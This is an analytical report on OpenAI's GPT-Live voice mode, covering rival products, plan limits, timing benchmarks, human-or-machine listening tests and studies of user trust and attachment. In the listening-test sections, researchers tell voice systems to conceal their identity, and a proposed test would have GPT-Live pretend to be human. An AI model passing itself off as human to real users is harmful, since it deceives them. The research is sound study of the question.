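Reviewers compare ChatGPT's voice most often with Google's Gemini Live. Just after GPT-Live launched, Android Authority wrote in *ChatGPT just got a Gemini Live rival that can actually keep talking* (2026) that GPT-Live seemed to have the advantage, because in OpenAI's demonstrations it responded more naturally than Gemini Live does in long conversations. In a comparison made before GPT-Live existed, the outlet had found that ChatGPT's older voice gave "a significantly better experience for free" and feared that Gemini Live would frustrate some of Google's most loyal users.

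Leikeji, which had used both Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, was less impressed by GPT-Live's novelty. It said that Google and ByteDance had released voice models in March and April that could listen while speaking, and that OpenAI was catching up. However, Gemini did badly in Chinese, often mishearing the reviewer's Mandarin and sometimes taking it for another language. Doubao coped best with background noise and with the rhythms and vagueness of spoken Chinese, although it was also more inclined to interrupt. Doubao could therefore be the most natural of the three for a Chinese speaker, though English-language reviews seldom mention it.

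Gemini Live was better at combining speech with video. Users can point a camera at something and ask about it in the same conversation. ChatGPT users who want live video have to go back to Advanced Voice Mode, which still has the old turn-based timing and the faults that GPT-Live fixed.

Google then improved its own voice. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that Google announced its "most advanced live dialogue models yet" on 15 September and put one of them into Gemini Live. The new model scored 82.6 on the Speech to Speech Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to Blake (2026) in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra scored 81.5. Blake also reported that Gemini could respond within half a second and keep track of the conversation when a user interrupted it. The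 1.1-point gap doesn't show which model a person would rather talk to, but it suggests that the advantage Android Authority saw in July was no longer a clear technical lead.

Twelve days later, Wankhede (2026) compared the two products for Engadget in *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice*. Wankhede observed that it is hard to hold a conversation with a robot, but found that both products spoke more naturally than before. This is a weaker claim than the Polish headline about a bot nobody could recognise, and the article doesn't compare either voice with a person's. It also appeared less than three weeks before GPT-Live-1.1, so it describes a ChatGPT voice that OpenAI has since changed.

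## Which version people heard: free and paid

People who praise or complain about ChatGPT's voice have not all been talking to the same model. When GPT-Live launched in July, subscribers got GPT-Live-1 and free users got the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. If the smaller model sounds noticeably worse, that may explain some of the disagreement.

### What each plan includes

The table covers the four consumer plans. The hour limits are the ones OpenAI listed on its help page at the end of November.

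| | Free | Go | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice model from 8 July | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 |
| Voice model from 9 September | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 |
| Voice model from 15 October | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | GPT-Live-1.1 | GPT-Live-1.1 |
| Reasoning levels at launch | No choice | Instant, Medium, High | Instant, Medium, High | Instant, Medium, High |
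| Background model at launch | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, or GPT-5.5 Thinking at Medium and High | Same as Go | Same as Go |
| Limit in any 24 hours | "Limited", no figure | 3 hours | 3 hours | 15 hours at $100 a month, none at $200 |
| At the limit, before 9 September | Not stated | Not stated | Switch to GPT-Live-1 mini | Switch to GPT-Live-1 mini |
| At the limit now | Voice may end, text continues | Voice may end, text continues | Voice may end, text continues | Voice may end, text continues ($100 plan) |

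Quip is OpenAI's name for the mini version of GPT-Live-1.1.

OpenAI counts voice usage over a rolling 24 hours, so a Plus user who talks from six until nine in the evening gets no time back until six the next evening. OpenAI's launch notes gave no number of hours for any consumer plan. The company still gives none for free users and warns only that their limits may change. Engadget reported in *ChatGPT: What's free in 2026 and what isn't?* that free users could send unlimited text messages from the week of 10 August. However, OpenAI keeps a separate limit on voice.

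On 9 September, OpenAI announced that Plus and Pro users would "no longer switch to GPT-Live mini" when they reached their limit, so until then they did switch. A subscriber who talked for long enough in July or August would have finished the session on the free model. The most thorough testers were therefore the most likely to have heard both versions, perhaps without noticing. Also on 9 September, Go subscribers lost GPT-Live-1 and got up to three hours a day of the mini instead, so a Go subscriber's opinions from August and October are about different models.

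ChatGPT is supposed to tell people when they reach a limit, but it doesn't always, according to *GPT Live unavailable in normal chats*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One user complained there that what looked like an ordinary voice conversation had silently started using up the allowance for Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and programming. The user wanted the app to show how much voice time was left and to warn people before drawing on another allowance. The complaint suggests that people can't always tell from the app which service they are using.

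GPT-Live did not reach Business workspaces until 23 July, according to OpenAI's release notes for that plan, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). The workspaces included one hour of voice chat, after which each minute cost five credits, the unit in which OpenAI bills workspaces for extra use. Anyone who tried ChatGPT's voice on a Business account in the two weeks before 23 July heard one of the older voices.

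By the end of November the terms were much better. Business Standard included three hours and Business Premium 15, and each extra minute cost 1.25 credits, a quarter of the July price. Teachers on the K-12 plan got three hours. Some large companies and universities paid from the first minute, and companies billed in dollars paid five cents a minute, or $3 an hour. Where the model was stated, these plans used GPT-Live-1.1, not Quip.

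### What a subscription buys

Both the free and paid models support full-duplex conversation, according to OpenAI's system card. Free users therefore got the main improvement over Advanced Voice Mode on the first day.

For quick background work, both versions also used the same text model at launch. If a free user and a subscriber on the Instant setting had both asked about trains to Leeds, GPT-5.5 Instant would have looked up the timetable for each. The versions differed in the model that produced the speech, and a smaller one might be a little worse at timing its murmurs or answering easy questions.

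Subscribers could also choose Medium or High, and GPT-Live-1 then passed hard questions to GPT-5.5 Thinking, which spends longer on a problem before answering. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* gives OpenAI's scores for the High setting on two tests:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-Live-1 at High | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 84.2% | 45.3% |
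| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts by searching the web | 75.2% | 0.7% |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Advanced Voice Mode did better than that but still got more than half of the questions wrong. These are large gains for anyone who wants to discuss chemistry aloud, but the scores don't measure how human the voice sounds, since a flat, robotic voice reading out the same answers would get the same scores.

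The scores also overstate what free users received. GPT-Live-1 earned them with the slower background model, which the mini couldn't call.

GPT-Live-1 speaks the answer at every reasoning level, whether GPT-5.5 spent one second on it or ten. The recordings OpenAI published at launch included one of Standard and one of GPT-Live-1. Both used GPT-5.5 Instant, yet OpenAI described only the GPT-Live-1 recording as fast, natural and expressive. OpenAI chose the recordings to flatter the new product, but since the text model was the same, the contrast had to come from how each system handles speech.

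A higher level could make the conversation slightly less natural, because GPT-Live has a longer wait to fill. The extra delay didn't bother the Engadget writer, but a harder question might take longer, and subscribers paying for the best answers would then hear phrases like "let me check that" most often.

OpenAI dropped the three levels on 9 September. Users now pick a background model and its reasoning effort with the same controls they use for typed chats, and the choices depend on their plan. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 Luna as the default text model for Free and Go, and an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro. If voice follows the same division, free and paying users, who got the same help with quick questions in July, probably no longer do.

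### What neither version could do

Besides lacking live video and screen sharing, neither model could connect to apps such as a user's email or calendar at launch. OpenAI added app connections on 23 September, and free users can use whichever apps their plan supports. When an action needs approval, the user has to tap a button, because ChatGPT doesn't accept a spoken yes. This prevents a television in the background from approving an action, but it interrupts a hands-free conversation.

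OpenAI was less clear about files. It wrote in the launch announcement that Voice "continues to support" uploads, but its release notes list file uploads in GPT-Live as new on 7 August. GPT-Live began supporting Projects, which keep related chats and instructions together, on the same day. The preset personalities that users can choose for typed chats still don't apply to GPT-Live on any plan. This may be partly why some people feel they are talking to a different assistant.

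Users who prefer an older voice can open Settings, then Voice, and select Advanced or Standard. TechRadar explained the day after the launch that they can also tap the "Live" label at the top of a voice chat on a phone, or use the ChatGPT drop-down menu on the web. OpenAI will retire both older voices on 11 December and switch anyone who still has one selected to GPT-Live. Only eligible subscribers have been able to go back to Advanced for video and screen sharing.

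### Does the plan explain the disagreement?

Graham Barlow of TechRadar and the reviewers for Engadget and the Chinese outlet Leikeji almost certainly heard GPT-Live-1.

Barlow and the Engadget writer were impressed, but the Leikeji reviewer was put off by stalls and a foreign accent. All three had the larger model, so their plans can't explain the difference. Language is a much likelier explanation, because the Leikeji reviewer was speaking Chinese. The user who caught ChatGPT miscounting the letters in "strawberry" was also talking to GPT-Live-1, so paying didn't guarantee correct answers.

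It is unclear which version most of the others used. Willison wrote only of "the new model". M.G. Siegler and the user in Gizmodo's article, who both complained about the murmuring, could have been using either. TechRadar's David Nield wrote that free and paying users get "slightly different models", but it is unclear which one Nield spent hours talking to. In its digest of ZDNET's test, AInauten calls GPT-Live-1 the stronger model, but it is describing the plans, not which version the tester heard.

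The plan could still matter more among ordinary users than among reviewers. Technology writers often have a subscription, while people who try a new feature once and complain about it online often don't. If the mini handles pauses less well, published reviews would be more favorable than public opinion even if everyone applied the same standard. OpenAI's launch recordings could have widened the gap, because they featured GPT-Live-1, and a free user who liked them would have talked to a different model in the app.

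Some early critics may not have heard GPT-Live. TechRadar warned on launch day that the rollout could take a few days to reach everybody, so someone who opened the app that evening and found it as clumsy as ever might have been talking to the older Advanced Voice Mode. The "Live" label would have shown which version they had, but only if they knew to look for it. The gradual rollout can't explain complaints about murmuring during the user's turn, since Advanced Voice Mode couldn't do that.

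Isolating the effect of the plan would require holding the same conversations with GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, in the same language and on the same connection, preferably without knowing which was which. No such comparison is known. Reviewers have been more interested in comparing ChatGPT with its competitors, as Wankhede did with Gemini Live. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from OpenAI, whose raters compared each version with Advanced Voice Mode. They preferred both to the older voice, and chose GPT-Live-1 slightly more often than they chose the mini. That suggests the mini is somewhat worse to talk to, but much closer to GPT-Live-1 than to the voice both replaced.

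Go subscribers are best placed to compare the two models, because OpenAI moved them from the larger one to the smaller one in September. If the difference were glaring, many of them should have noticed. But their reports would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI updated the background models on the same day. A subscriber who found ChatGPT's answers better and its timing worse would have had no way of knowing which change caused which effect.

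## What listening tests show

Unlike reviewers' impressions, a listening test could settle how human ChatGPT sounds. OpenAI ran a preference test on GPT-Live, which measures which of two systems people like better. Nobody appears to have published a discrimination test of it, which would measure whether people can tell it from a human. Researchers have run discrimination tests on older voice systems and on cloned voices, and the results depend heavily on what the listeners heard.

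### OpenAI's preference test

For the launch, OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, they preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7 per cent of the time and GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 per cent. They also rated turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural each interaction felt.

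Kira (2026), in *What is GPT-Live?*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service AI, also gives average scores from OpenAI's evaluation:

| | Preferred to Advanced Voice Mode | Flow, out of 7 | Pleasantness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 75.7% | 4.96 | 5.19 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 69.2% | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Advanced Voice Mode | – | 3.80 | 3.82 |

The mini scored slightly less than halfway between the old voice and the larger GPT-Live-1, though it looks almost as good as GPT-Live-1 in the percentages. The difference between the free and paid versions may therefore be bigger than it appears from the percentages alone.

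GPT-Live-1 scored about five out of seven for flow, roughly one point more than the voice it replaced. OpenAI didn't report a human score on the same scale, so it's hard to say how close that is to a person. People might rate a phone call with a pleasant stranger 5.5 or 6.8.

OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of raters, how OpenAI recruited them, what languages they spoke or the margin of error. It also does not make clear whether the raters talked to both systems themselves or listened to other people's conversations, or whether they knew which system was which. A rater who knew which voice was new might have favoured it for that reason.

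The difference of 6.5 percentage points between the two new models could easily be luck if each had 200 comparisons, but probably not if each had 1,000. The preference for GPT-Live-1 over the old voice is much larger and would be convincing even with 100 comparisons, if OpenAI chose the raters and conversations fairly.

But this test could not show that GPT-Live passes for human, however many raters it used, because it compared GPT-Live with an older machine rather than a person. Even if every rater had preferred GPT-Live-1, all of them could still have recognised it as a machine within seconds.

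People can also prefer a voice for reasons that have nothing to do with sounding human, such as its patience.

### Two objections from Zimubang

Zimubang, the Chinese outlet that reported early complaints about GPT-Live, objected the morning after the launch that OpenAI had compared GPT-Live only with its own previous model, so nobody could tell where it stood among other companies' voice systems. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* makes the same point and adds that OpenAI's strongest claims rest on internal benchmarks. Zimubang also said that OpenAI tends to define new evaluations around whatever its latest model does well.

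The other objection was that OpenAI had tested the whole system and not the voice layer, the part that listens and speaks. GPT-5.5 contributed much to the higher scores on science questions and web searches, so Zimubang thought they did not prove that the voice layer itself had improved greatly.

This objection is strongest for those two tests, but it also partly applies to the preference test. In a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes, a rater hears the answers as well as the voice, so some raters may have preferred GPT-Live because its answers were better informed. Separate questions about interruptions and flow reduce this problem, but people who enjoy a conversation may well rate everything about it more generously.

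OpenAI could have separated the two effects by having raters compare GPT-Live-1 on its fastest setting with the older Standard voice, since both could use GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Full Duplex Bench

In September, OpenAI published a comparison that addresses part of Zimubang's second objection. It reported that GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1, its earlier voice model for developers, by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench. This benchmark mostly measures when a system speaks, so a better-informed text model helps less, but the comparison was still with another OpenAI model. OpenAI also reported first place on Tau3, but that test measures whether voice agents complete customer-service tasks.

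Outside researchers created Full Duplex Bench, which has several versions. OpenAI's descriptions of its tests match three of those versions. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains how the first two work.

Version 1.0 plays audio of a user to the system and checks four behaviours. The main measure is the turn-over rate, the share of samples in which the system takes the turn. This rate should be low when the user has only paused to think, and high when the user has finished speaking or has interrupted the system. For backchannels, the system should make sounds like "mhmm" without taking the turn, and the benchmark also compares the timing of these sounds with when people made them.

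There are 353 samples for pauses, 200 for interruptions, 119 for finished turns and only 55 for backchannels, so the backchannel result is the least certain, although backchannels are the murmurs that annoyed some of GPT-Live's users.

Version 1.5 tests what the system does if, while it is talking, the user interrupts, says "mhmm" or speaks to somebody else, or there is other speech in the background. It records whether the system responds or carries on, and how quickly it stops and starts. Version 3 has 100 scenarios recorded by 12 speakers on everyday microphones, according to *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026). The system has to use software tools to carry out spoken requests, and GPT-4o judges its answers.

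A 30-point gain on tests like these is good evidence that GPT-Live-1 has better timing than OpenAI's earlier model. Speak, the language-tutoring company, also found far fewer interruptions. But the benchmark doesn't measure timbre or accent.

The benchmark has limits even as a test of timing. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes the original version as static, mostly English and limited to single turns. Its user is a recording, so it can't become impatient after repeated bad interruptions as a real user would.

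Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *DuplexAct* that existing benchmarks measure whether a behaviour occurs, not whether it succeeds. A system that says "mhmm" disruptively can get the same score for occurrence as one that says it well. They built a larger test, with 4,691 samples, that also checks what the system does afterwards. For example, a system that makes a doubtful sound while the user is talking should follow up with a relevant question. The 14 models they tested, which included GPT-Realtime-2.1 but not GPT-Live, often followed up poorly.

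In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) came closer to testing whether a machine's timing is human. They took 176 casual conversations between people and found moments when one speaker paused and the other stayed silent. Then they gave voice systems the conversation up to that point, played them the pause, and compared what the systems did with what the listener had done.

The people had stayed silent at every pause, and none of the six systems came close to that. The commercial systems, including an OpenAI model from August 2025, almost never stayed silent. They spoke either during the pause or after the speaker had resumed. Two full-duplex models did better, with Nvidia's PersonaPlex staying silent at 22 per cent of the pauses and Kyutai's Moshi at 39 per cent. The researchers had picked pauses that were especially tempting to fill, so the systems would go wrong less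 often in an ordinary conversation. When it was their turn to speak, all six tended to talk for longer than the person had.

GPT-Live wasn't one of the six. It shares its full-duplex design with Moshi and PersonaPlex, but it is newer, comes from a much larger company, and could be far better at this. Bastani and Modarressi point out that OpenAI's release reported people's preferences but not which individual decisions about speaking the model got right.

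### What 50 per cent means in a discrimination test

In a discrimination test, a listener hears a speaker and says whether it is a person or a machine. If half of the speakers are human, someone who guesses will get about 50 per cent right. A score near 50 per cent means listeners can't tell the difference, and a score near 100 per cent means they almost always can. In OpenAI's preference test, by contrast, 50 per cent would have meant people liked the new machine no better than the old one.

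If listeners get 60 of 100 judgements right, the sample is too small to show whether they are much better than guessing. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or 9.6 points, so it runs from about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give, to about 70 per cent.

With 600 right answers out of 1,000, the interval would shrink to 57 to 63 per cent, and we could be confident that people were hearing some difference. Both calculations assume independent judgements. If ten people each judged ten voices, one person with a very good ear would affect ten answers, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

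A small test can also make a machine look better than it is, because it can miss a real ability to tell the machine's voice from a human's. If listeners got 52 out of 100 right, the confidence interval would run from about 42 to 62 per cent, so a headline saying that people can't tell the difference could be wrong.

The overall score can also hide a bias. Someone who answers "human" every time will get 50 per cent right without listening. A more informative measure compares how often listeners call the machine human with how often they call real people human. If the two rates are the same, listeners can't tell the difference.

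### A test with spoken conversations

In *Human or Machine?*, a paper presented at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first Turing test of systems that take in speech and answer in speech. In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, people try to tell a machine from a human in conversation.

The researchers recorded 28 people talking to nine systems, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao, in English or Chinese. The conversations typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In many of them, the researchers gave the system a role, such as a taxi driver or the speaker's mother, and told it not to reveal its identity. They then mixed these recordings with conversations between people in an online game, where players had to say whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, 397 players had made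 2,968 judgements.

In English, players judged GPT-4o to be human 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for real people. The best of the nine systems, Kimi K1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 30.8 per cent. In Chinese, GPT-4o scored 23 per cent and real people 70 per cent.

Li and colleagues published counts that work out to about 60 judgements for each system in each language. By the same calculation as above, GPT-4o's English result has an interval of roughly 15 to 37 per cent. That is too wide to establish whether Kimi was really better than GPT-4o, but both scored far below the real people.

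Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 50 per cent, which is too low for this design. If players called a system human half of the time and real people human 87 per cent of the time, they would clearly be hearing a difference, and with equal numbers of each they would get about 68 per cent right. None of the nine systems reached 50 per cent, so this doesn't change the result, but a later system could pass the test and still be fairly easy to detect.

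A 50 per cent pass mark makes more sense when a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to choose between them. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a test of this kind that used written chats. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a particular persona, and much less often when it wasn't. So a machine could already pass for human in writing while nine others were failing in speech. The tests used different models and designs, but the contrast suggests that choosing humanlike words was no longer the hardest part of seeming human.

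Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to humans on logic, memory and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation, stress and emotion, and seldom said "um" or made breathing sounds. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too readily. However, three experts revised 29 per cent of the ratings while knowing which speakers were machines, which could have led them to mark the machines down for sounding mechanical.

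The test did not include GPT-Live, which launched ten months after the judgements were collected. The result is more relevant to Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on GPT-4o when OpenAI first showed it. GPT-Live would probably do better, since raters found it more natural than Advanced Voice Mode, but it could improve greatly on 26 per cent and still fall well short of 87 per cent.

The recordings would also have hidden much of what is new about GPT-Live, whose main improvement is in its timing. Li and colleagues evened out the gaps between speakers so that a slow internet connection wouldn't reveal which speaker was a machine. They removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt like people. Both were sensible ways to make the comparison fair in 2025.

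### Tests with recorded sentences

People do much worse when they hear only a short recording of a cloned voice, which software generates to imitate a particular person. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people using the commercial service ElevenLabs. They played a mixture of real and cloned clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, which is better than chance.

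*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also used ElevenLabs. It tested clones and "generic" AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person. Each voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows, and each experiment had 50 listeners. In one experiment, listeners judged the generic voices to be human 41 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for real voices. In another, they judged the clones to be human 58 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for real voices, a difference small enough to be chance.

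Both experiments used the same recordings of real people, but listeners called them human much less often when the other voices were clones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that very convincing clones made listeners second-guess themselves. When the researchers then tested all three kinds of voice in one experiment, listeners again called the clones human almost as often as the real people.

| Test | What listeners heard | Called the machine human | Called real people human |
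|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o in English | Conversations, typically 20–60 seconds | 26% | 87% |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | Clips averaging 5 seconds | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | One read sentence | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | One read sentence | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices, combined experiment | One read sentence | 39% | 72% |
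| Lavan and colleagues, clones, combined experiment | One read sentence | 70% | 72% |

Both teams used the same cloning service, but Barrington's listeners heard a clear difference and Lavan's heard almost none. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and other noises from all of the recordings and regenerated any AI clips with obvious faults. They also gave the software about four minutes of speech from each person to imitate, whereas Barrington and colleagues gave it only two short responses. Either difference in method could explain the result. Companies probably also choose and clean up the demonstration clips on their websites, so those clips may be more like Lavan's recordings.

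Listeners did even worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), with average accuracy below chance on 16 clips in the style of scam calls. Many took hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a human, but AI voices can now produce all of these. A score reliably below 50 per cent would mean that people could hear a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. With only 16 clips, though, a few unusually convincing fakes or stilted human readers could have pulled the average down.

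*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably detect AI voices by ear. It cites the 60 per cent figure from Barrington and colleagues, so its conclusion partly repeats theirs. None of these three tests included GPT-Live. Barrington and Lavan finished theirs before it existed, and all three used recordings instead of live conversations.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's nine voices are more like Lavan's clones or the generic voices that listeners could usually detect. OpenAI doesn't let users clone a voice, but that doesn't show how it made these nine.

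### Why a clip and a conversation can give different answers

Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately than shorter ones, and spontaneous speech more accurately than read speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, the median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the follow-up couldn't fully separate the two effects. Li and colleagues found no clear effect of length, but hardly any of their conversations were shorter than 25 seconds, so most of the benefit of listening longer may come in the first half-minute.

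A sentence read aloud also leaves out conversational timing and the speaker's own choice of words. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani note that people in conversation switch speakers in a fraction of a second. A listener can't judge that timing when only one person is speaking.

In a live conversation, a listener who suspects a machine can also test it by stopping halfway through a sentence, talking over it, or asking how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", which GPT-Live got wrong in July. Someone listening to a recording, even a long one, is limited to the questions the original speaker asked.

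Researchers can replace a bad clip before a listening test, but if GPT-Live stalls or laughs at the wrong moment in the sixth minute of a live conversation, the other person hears it. A system that sounds perfect in 99 sentences out of 100 would usually pass a one-sentence test, but people would often notice that it isn't human in a long conversation.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Barrington and colleagues warn that listeners may be easier to fool outside the laboratory, because people in a conversation have to think about what to say next and can't give the voice their full attention. Good timing could also make up for a slightly artificial voice. Someone who hears a well-placed "mhmm" might blame an odd vowel on the phone line, while in an isolated clip nothing would distract them from the vowel.

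Listeners' experience with AI also affects their scores. In Li's test, the players who knew most about AI got 79 per cent right, and those who knew least got 64 per cent. Regular ChatGPT users have a further advantage because it has only a few voices. Someone who talks to the Maple voice every morning would probably recognise it on the telephone, however human it sounded. A test that recruited only ChatGPT users could therefore make GPT-Live seem less humanlike than it would to people who didn't know its voices.

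A test of whether people can tell GPT-Live from a human would need live conversations lasting several minutes, in which each participant talks to either a person or the model over the same kind of connection. About 400 independent judgements would give a margin of error of five percentage points for one language and one version of the model. The researchers would also have to tell GPT-Live to pretend to be human, as Li and colleagues did with many of their systems, because participants would immediately identify a voice that introduced itself as ChatGPT.

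## Attachment and misplaced trust among users

Unlike participants in a discrimination test, ChatGPT's users know they are listening to a machine. A humanlike voice could still lead them to become attached to it or to believe its wrong answers more readily.

OpenAI raised both concerns long before GPT-Live. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, says that audio might make people more inclined to treat the model as a person. It adds that a humanlike voice might worsen misplaced trust in hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

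The Deep View's *Why the latest ChatGPT Voice feels more human*, a newsletter article from the week of GPT-Live's launch, also argued that people are more likely to believe something that sounds more human, and that GPT-Live still has "the same hallucination issues as every other AI model". Its writer had used Advanced Voice Mode regularly and thought that mode's quirks made it obvious that the speaker was an AI. If The Deep View is right, those quirks were useful reminders to be careful.

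### Do people believe a humanlike voice more?

The argument combines the claims that people believe spoken answers more than written ones and that they believe humanlike voices more than robotic ones. Researchers have found some support for the first claim and much less for the second.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions. Everyone saw written answers, and those who also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud rated them as more accurate. The effect was larger for questions about health than for questions about medication or careers. But the voice didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere, and finding an answer slightly more convincing does little harm if they do check it.

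Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, found the same rise in perceived accuracy among 1,530 adults aged 18 to 78. The youngest adults trusted the system least, but the voice raised their ratings about as much as it raised everyone else's.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,222 people, on how well people judge the accuracy of information. Participants received the same material as an encyclopaedia entry, as a chatbot's answer that appeared as if someone were typing it, or in the voice of an assistant. Half of the topics contained errors or contradictions. In both experiments, listeners were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate material than people who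 read the encyclopaedia entry.

ChatGPT users usually choose between talking and typing, though, so the comparison with the typed answer matters more. Listeners did worse than readers in one experiment, but the other found no significant difference. People also had a slightly weaker sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they heard the voice than when they watched the answer being typed. So if speech does make errors harder to catch, the reason may be that listeners can't reread, which would be just as true of a robotic voice.

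*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) compared a humanlike voice with a robotic one. In the study, 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and then listened to an AI recommend one. One voice breathed audibly and said "ähm", the German "um", while the other was flat and low. When the AI disagreed with their choice, participants changed it 45.7 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the voices. They rated the humanlike voice as more trustworthy but no more competent.

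This is the closest test of The Deep View's argument, and it is weak evidence against it. The participants found both voices fairly artificial, and GPT-Live may be much more convincing. The estimates for changed diagnoses were also too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The participants were judging invented cases, which may be quite different from asking about their own chest pain.

A chatbot can mislead people through text alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), each participant discussed four reasoning questions with an AI by text, and the researchers then measured how often it persuaded them on a fifth. When people never learned the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong all four times persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that had been right all four times. When people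 did learn the answers, the rates were 21 per cent for the AI that had been wrong and 67 per cent for the one that had been right.

In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people relied on AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent. This casts some doubt on the idea that sounding human makes a machine more credible. If people already trust a computer's answers more than a person's, a voice that sounded less like a computer might lose some authority.

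GPT-Live's answers became much better at the same time as its voice. Trust is misplaced only when it exceeds accuracy, so users may be right to believe the new voice more than the old one. But GPT-Live gives wrong answers in the same assured voice as right ones, and someone discussing chemistry on a walk usually can't tell them apart.

Hesitations could mislead people too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that listeners judge a speaker's confidence partly by pitch, speed and filled pauses. A friend who says "um, let me check" is often unsure, but GPT-Live usually says it while running a search, and the answer that follows may be more reliable than one it gives at once. For example, it miscounted the letters in "seventeen" without a long pause.

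### What the 2025 studies found about attachment

OpenAI's warning about attachment came from its own testing, in which some early testers of GPT-4o used language that suggested they were forming a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It thought a relationship with a model might help lonely people, but might also reduce their need for human company and affect healthy relationships.

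OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than three million real conversations for emotional signs, such as loneliness or affectionate language, so that nobody had to read them. In a separate preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

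That is only weak evidence that a voice invites attachment, because people choose whether to talk or type. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably type, and someone who has had a bad day may prefer to talk. Comparing the two voices is more revealing. The signs appeared slightly more often with the older Standard voice than with the more natural Advanced Voice Mode, which Phang and colleagues suggest may be because people were not yet used to Advanced Voice Mode.

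They also surveyed more than 4,000 users, many of whom had at some point been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. These heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did, and they reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. That may matter when OpenAI retires the older voices.

A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could look healthy even if a few were in serious trouble. If one in a thousand of 100 million users became unhealthily dependent, that would still be 100,000 people.

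Because people choose how they use ChatGPT, only an experiment can show whether the voice itself makes a difference. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and wording. They also assigned each person to conversations on any topic, personal prompts such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal prompts such as how historical events had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

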